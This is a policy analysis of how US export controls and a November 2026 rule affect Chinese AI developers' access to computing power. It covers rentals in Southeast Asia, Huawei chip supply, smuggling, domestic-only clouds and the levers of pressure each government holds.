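Malaysian operators have an incentive to use Huawei's Ascend chips because they would not need an American licence to buy them or have to count their Chinese tenants. However, BIS has warned that using Ascend chips may itself violate US export controls. Some operators have already contracted for electricity with Chinese clients in mind and need to fill the space.

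Supply is the problem. The head of BIS put Huawei's maximum output for 2025 at 200,000 AI chips. Huawei's 910C does roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 12,500, and Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of 36,000:

200,000 × 12,500 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 69,000

If the whole output had been 910Cs, it would have matched about 69,000 B200s. Tencent's rental in Japan alone comes to 15,000. American officials had reason to make Huawei look weak, and press reports in September 2025 said the company planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Even that would equal only about 208,000 B200s to supply all of China and every foreign customer.

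Huawei has struggled to sell its AI chips abroad. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Ascend chips, roughly equivalent to 1,000 B200s. The government withdrew the statement within a day, after the White House reacted publicly, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. Later that year Huawei reportedly offered a few thousand older chips to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand, but no sale was known by July.

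The November rule probably makes the shortage worse for hosts. If China expected to rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad and now can't, its other sources would have to grow by almost half to make up the difference. Much of that demand will fall on Huawei. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips, and that the new chips Huawei plans for 2027 will still trail Nvidia's best. Beijing is unlikely to let Huawei ship scarce chips to Johor while DeepSeek is waiting for them.

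It is also unclear who would rent Ascend chips in Malaysia. Chinese developers came there for Nvidia chips they could not buy at home. They can use Ascend chips in China, closer to their engineers and beyond the reach of American surveillance. A Malaysian data centre full of Ascend chips would have to find other customers, such as local companies that run finished Chinese models, which need far less capacity than a large training run does. Some of the displaced developers are instead looking to rent data centres in the United States and Europe through local companies with no obvious Chinese ties.

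The argument is therefore premature for AI training, but it could become sound within a few years. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says in the Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times that China's priority is to wean itself off the United States in "the next two to three years". The Southeast Asian leases that Chinese customers signed before the rule run for five to seven years.

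## Clouds that have no foreign operations

A Chinese developer that loses access to the chips it rents in Malaysia can try to move its work to a cloud inside China. Some providers there do almost all their business at home, so other governments have few foreign operations to threaten. The United States and Russia also have domestic-only clouds. But most of these clouds still depend on a foreign investor, a small office abroad or, above all, foreign chips.

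### Who stays at home

The three state-owned Chinese phone companies, China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, run some of the country's largest clouds. China Telecom reported 2024 cloud revenue of about 114 billion yuan ($16 billion), roughly three times what Huawei Cloud earned from outside customers, though China Telecom defines cloud services broadly. All three also sell network connections and data-centre space in places such as Hong Kong, Singapore and Frankfurt, mainly to Chinese businesses abroad. But China Mobile's international business brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue in 2024.

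The United States has already used most of its power over that foreign business. Its telecoms regulator refused China Mobile a licence in 2019, then revoked China Telecom's in 2021 and China Unicom's in 2022. The New York Stock Exchange delisted all three companies in 2021 because of an American investment ban. China Telecom and China Mobile then each raised roughly 50 billion yuan in Shanghai within about a year.

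Local governments sponsor many other computing centres. By mid-2024 China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres, according to Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that more than 30 cities are developing such centres, often through state-owned companies, and that the central government has encouraged cities to build moderately ahead of demand. The armed forces and the national supercomputing centres publish much less about their machines and have no known foreign business.

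American clouds with no foreign operations tend to be young. Voltage Park started in 2023 with about 24,000 H100s, all in the United States. CoreWeave, a larger rival, also started with only domestic data centres but now has them in several European countries, so an American provider may stay domestic for only a few years.

The Russian providers Yandex Cloud and VK Cloud serve mostly Russian customers, but each has opened a region in Kazakhstan. Cloud.ru, which grew out of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, is closer to a purely domestic provider. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, so all three would find it hard to replace their best chips.

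| Provider | Business abroad | Investors and lenders | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, China Mobile, China Unicom | Small | Shares in Hong Kong and Shanghai; mostly Chinese lenders | Increasingly Chinese |
| Chinese city and provincial centres | None or almost none | Public money and Chinese banks | Chinese and Nvidia |
| Chinese military and national supercomputing centres | None known | State budget | Largely Chinese, as far as outsiders can tell |
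| Voltage Park | None at its start | American | Nvidia |
| Yandex Cloud, VK Cloud | A region each in Kazakhstan | Mostly Russian | Foreign, hard to replace |

### Why most of the pressure fails

Suppose the US government wants China Telecom to stop training a large model in Guizhou, in south-western China. No host country can cut off the electricity there, and no American company has an account to close. China Telecom sells nothing to European shoppers, so parcel duties and platform fines are useless against it. Blacklisting its Singapore subsidiary would inconvenience some Chinese exporters, but the machines in Guizhou would keep running. In the earlier model of compliance, a provider with nothing at risk abroad ignores the threat no matter how likely punishment is.

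The US government would also know less about the job, because no American firm has records of what China Telecom runs in Guizhou.

Denying chips can still work, because even a provider with no foreign operations needs a supply of them. The United States tried this against Chinese supercomputers in 2015. It placed three supercomputing centres on the Entity List, along with the military university that had built Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. It also refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade to the machine. The university designed its own chips instead and finished the upgrade two to three years late. By then, another Chinese supercomputer, built with Chinese processors, had become the world's fastest.

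Denial therefore delayed one machine but did not stop China from building fast ones. An AI cloud is harder to equip because it needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and China has found it much harder to manufacture chips in that quantity than to design them.

### How much computing power is out of reach

Before the November 2026 rule, the Institute for Progress forecast how China would get its computing power, counting chips by the number of H100s they equal in power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of the South China Morning Post's account, reports that by this count China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and would have 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The part it rents abroad would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million.

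ServerNews also reports that 65 per cent of China's computing power runs on US-designed chips. If that share still holds at the end of 2027 and all the rented and smuggled chips are US-designed, the total divides as shown below. The 7 per cent figure for smuggling comes from The Business Times.

| Source, end of 2027 | Share | H100-equivalents | What the United States can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
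| Rented abroad | 32% | 2.8 million | Restrict the data centre's chips |
| Smuggled into China | 7% | 0.6 million | Stop further shipments |
| Other US-designed chips in China | 26% | 2.3 million | Refuse licences for further sales |
| Chinese and other designs | 35% | 3.1 million | Restrict chipmaking tools, memory and software |

Even a rule that stopped every foreign rental would leave about 6 million H100-equivalents inside China:

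8.8 million − 2.8 million = 6.0 million

That is 30 per cent more than all the computing power China uses today, at home and abroad. Measures against foreign operations can therefore slow the growth of Chinese computing power but cannot reduce it below its present level.

This is only a forecast, and estimates of the current total differ. *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (24 часа, 2026) reports that at the end of September 2026 a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 2,592 exaflops (quintillion operations a second). If those are 16-bit operations, that equals about 2.6 million H100s. The Institute for Progress figures imply 3.6 million H100 equivalents inside China. Both numbers are hard to check, and an official count would presumably leave out smuggled chips.

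The foreign share also matters more for the largest training runs than the totals suggest. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rentals supply about a fifth of China's computing power but a third of what is useful for training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters. It puts that third at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which leaves roughly 2.4 million in China. In April, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had put rentals at more than a third of the overall total. It acknowledged that its range was very wide and cited this as a reason to make cloud providers report on their customers.

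### Chinese chips and licensed American ones

By most estimates, China makes very few AI chips compared with Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumes a high output for Huawei, of two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027 because Nvidia is growing faster. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the 2026 figure below 4 per cent. The Institute for Progress predicted in December 2025 that Chinese production would reach 1 to 2 per cent of American production in 2026.

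These small percentages can mislead, because Nvidia's output is enormous. Two million of Huawei's 910C chips would equal about 1.6 million H100s:

2,000,000 × 12,500 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1.58 million

According to ChinaTalk, the leading American developer Anthropic was using roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The lower target of 600,000 Huawei 910Cs for 2026 would equal about 474,000 H100s, enough for some very large training runs if a government gave most of the chips to one or two developers.

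The main disagreement is about what limits Huawei's output. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced production lines for them. But each finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP said that CXMT, China's main memory maker, had not reached mass production of this memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. If both analyses are right, memory is the most effective thing the United States and its allies can withhold from China's domestic clouds. BIS has restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024.

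The United States itself also supplies chips to these clouds. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the licensing terms of January 2026 allow sales of about 890,000 H200-class chips. That is nearly a third of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that China had expected to rent abroad. According to reports that the Select Committee cites, Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance that could bring in more than 400,000 chips, but it is unclear how many have arrived.

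Beijing limits this trade as well. The Institute for Security and Technology cites reports that Beijing sometimes lets companies import foreign chips only if they also buy Chinese ones, in a ratio of 70 to 30. The institute sees the H200 as a stopgap for China while its own production grows. It also doubts that the licence conditions will work inside China, where American officials can do little to check who uses a chip.

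BIS has been stricter about chips that Chinese firms want to put abroad. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without a decision. This is odd because an H200 in Shenzhen is much harder for the United States to monitor than one in Johor, where Malaysia could send inspectors and BIS could threaten to withhold future supplies.

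### Nvidia chips in China Telecom's network

The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips in China Telecom's network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava could not tell where the chips were. China Telecom connects other companies' machines to the internet and has some sites abroad, so the finding does not prove that it owns the chips or even that they are in China. It is also a very small number of chips, equivalent to 109 H100s by total processing performance.

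The evidence of location is better for Shanghai. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes loan filings for a data centre there linked to Megaspeed's former head. One borrower pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips to a Chinese bank as security for 96 million yuan. The filings suggest that at least some Chinese lenders accept restricted chips as ordinary collateral.

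Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary widely. In mid-2025 US officials thought that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached the country, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). The officials doubted that China could get the 115,000 chips intended for planned data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai. Epoch AI later estimated that China had smuggled in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of its computing power then.

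This third and the Institute for Progress's 7 per cent represent similar amounts. Seven per cent of 8.8 million is about 616,000, and the same smuggled stock becomes a much smaller share once the total has grown several times over. The main difference between the two estimates would then be how much smuggling continues after 2025.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says that less than 0.5 per cent of controlled products are diverted. It also says that approved countries use tens of millions of its processors. 0.5 per cent of 20 million would be 100,000 chips, four times what US officials had estimated.

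Smuggled chips have drawbacks for a domestic cloud besides the legal risk. Nvidia says it does not repair them, and a provider can hardly plan a cluster of 50,000 chips around deliveries that may stop at any time. They may suit a small research group better than a company that rents out computing power on five-year contracts.

### The remaining means of pressure

Chinese chip factories need foreign machines. The Select Committee found that China spent $38 billion on products and services from five large American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers in 2024. The Dutch company ASML sells deep-ultraviolet machines, which print circuits on chips, and China's share of those sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. By contrast, the Netherlands has kept ASML's more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. The committee credits that ban for China's continuing inability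 to make the most advanced chips at scale.

The committee wants countrywide controls on the chipmaking machines that China cannot make itself, and a ban on servicing those already in advanced factories. The servicing ban would gradually reduce output because the machines need constant maintenance. But Chinese factories have already found ways to keep older machines working without the manufacturers, and foreign toolmakers have a strong reason to oppose the ban because so many of their customers are Chinese. Controls on machines also take years to affect a cloud, so they can limit how many chips China Telecom will have in 2029 but cannot stop a training run next month.

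The November rule produced faster results at foreign chip factories. It no longer lets a factory certify for itself that a Chinese customer's chip is below the limits. ChinaTalk reports that TSMC and Samsung have since paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu. A Chinese cloud that relies on chips of its own design may therefore still depend on a factory in Taiwan or South Korea.

Software offers a similar opportunity earlier in the process, because Chinese designers still rely on Western programs to lay out their chips. In May 2025 BIS told the three main suppliers to stop selling these programs to China, and in early July it lifted the ban as part of a trade deal that also covered Chinese rare earths. The five-week ban was too short to do much harm, but a longer one could delay new designs. Many Chinese developers also depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Withholding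 updates would make their work less efficient without switching off any chips.

Restricting key staff gives the US less leverage than it used to. In October 2022 BIS barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and within days foreign toolmakers withdrew American engineers from Chinese plants. A similar rule for cloud engineers would probably have little effect on China Telecom or a city computing centre, because nearly all their staff are Chinese.

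Investors and lenders have more influence over Alibaba than over the domestic-only providers. Alibaba launched a $10 billion share sale in August to pay for computing infrastructure, according to The Straits Times, so an American investment ban could make its data centres in China more expensive. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates China's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 gigawatts in the United States. According to the same paper, the biggest tenant files no annual accounts with American regulators, and several of the largest landlords have never sold shares to the public. At the Shanghai site, another borrower has a parent company in Tokyo, which would give the Japanese government one company to question.

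That leaves the home government to enforce a limit. Beijing owns China Telecom and appoints its managers. If it accepted a limit on training runs, it could enforce it more easily in state-owned clouds than in private ones. But it could also secretly tell the same managers to break the limit, and they could hardly refuse. Other countries would want inspections, and the largest sites are few enough to visit. The Chinese figures for September 2026 include 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each.

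Washington would have to weigh a limit of this kind against its other aims. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between bargaining over technology controls and enforcing them strictly, and considers a middle path more likely than either. If Washington gives up controls on memory or machines in exchange for minerals, it will have less to offer Beijing later for a limit on training runs.

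### Moving work to domestic clouds

Investors reacted to the November rule as if a lot of work would move back to China. The Business Times reports that shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9 per cent the next day, while those of the AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6 per cent. The rule stood to bring SMIC more customers and deprive the developers of their best chips.

The loss in speed can be large. To match the computing power of the 15,000 Blackwell chips that Tencent rents in Japan, a Chinese provider would need about 43,200 of Huawei's 910Cs:

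15,000 × 36,000 ÷ 12,500 = 43,200

With only 15,000 of them, a job that takes 60 days in Japan would take about 173. In practice it would probably take longer, because Nvidia's software is more mature and its chips work together better in large clusters. The gap is wider for the newest products. In a paper published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and expects the ratio to reach 17 in 2027.

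Price is harder to estimate. The Institute for Progress calculated that a supercomputer in China built from H200s could match the best American ones for about 50 per cent more. One built from Huawei chips would probably cost more still, since it would need more chips. Less efficient chips also use more electricity, but China has plenty. The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* reports that China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025.

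ChinaTalk calculates that, by the end of 2028, every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule actually stops will delay China in reaching a given level of advanced computing power by a little over a month. The six months in its title therefore correspond to stopping somewhat less than 60 per cent of the rentals. ChinaTalk warns that its model covers only computing power, not the quality of the resulting AI, where Chinese developers can catch up partly by learning from American AI models.

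Some work may not have to move. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in Johor on ChinaTalk's list, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If ByteDance can show that it uses those machines only to recommend videos, the rule exempts them.

Alibaba says it will rely mainly on its own chips. Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on 19 November that the company was already training its next Qwen model on them. He expects these chips to handle the largest training runs by the first quarter of 2027. After that year, he expects its chip unit, T-Head, to provide the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips. Alibaba would buy chips from other Chinese makers to run finished models.

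Mr Wu also admitted that the change might slow Alibaba's expansion. 凤凰网's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026) reports him saying that the cloud unit's growth target might fall to between 30 and 45 per cent, compared with actual growth of 53 per cent in the latest quarter. He said Alibaba might also cut its long-term plan for computing capacity, which is for more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. Yicai says instead that the target "remains" 30 to 45 per cent, so the rule may not have caused a cut. Both reports say that Alibaba expects slower growth next year, and Mr Wu expects it to exceed 50 per cent again in the second half of 2028. A chief executive has a strong incentive to tell investors that a replacement is nearly ready, and Fong's *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole* points out that manufacturing, packaging and software are still serious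 obstacles.

Smaller developers may find it harder than Alibaba does to move their computing back to China. Mr Wu said that T-Head's best chips would go first to Alibaba's own models and its closest partners. A start-up that used to rent 1,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia could be among the last customers served.

A developer might instead rent computing power from a Chinese phone company. China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) entirely on Chinese chips. TelecomTV's *As China sidelines Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba step up* reports that China Unicom has put thousands of Chinese chips, including T-Head processors, in its Qinghai data centre. T-Head's chip reportedly performs about as well as the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That is good enough to run many finished models, but the Institute for Security and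 Technology cites an estimate that Nvidia's H200 is six times as powerful as the H20.

### A US provider with no business in China

Beijing would have similar trouble with an American cloud company that operates only in the United States. Suppose that Voltage Park runs a training job in Texas that breaks a limit both governments have accepted. China's commerce ministry could put the company on the Unreliable Entity List, which would shut it out of the Chinese market, but it sells nothing there. China could also forbid its own developers to rent from Voltage Park, but while chips are scarce, the company would soon find other customers.

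China's equivalent of withholding chips is withholding what goes into chips and data centres. Its suspended controls of October 2025 would have required case-by-case approval for rare earths used to make the most advanced chips. A long ban could slow Nvidia's production and so Voltage Park's supply of chips, but it would also hurt every other buyer, including those in countries whose support Beijing wants. American export controls are easier to target at a single company, because a supplier can usually find out who is buying a server, while a rare-earth exporter can't tell which cloud provider will eventually use a chip made with its magnets.

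Restricting Chinese exports of electrical equipment is another possibility. Wen Yonggang of Nanyang Technological University told The Straits Times that the United States depends heavily on imported transformers, including some from China. The International Energy Agency says that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. Restrictions would lengthen the wait for new data centres but would not affect machines that already have power. American buyers could also turn to Mexico or South Korea.

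China would therefore have to rely on the US government to stop Voltage Park. US officials could send inspectors and impose fines, but they might need a new law first. BIS can attach conditions to a chip only when someone exports or transfers it abroad, and the president's emergency powers deal with foreign threats. If both the provider and the customer were American, neither authority would clearly apply.
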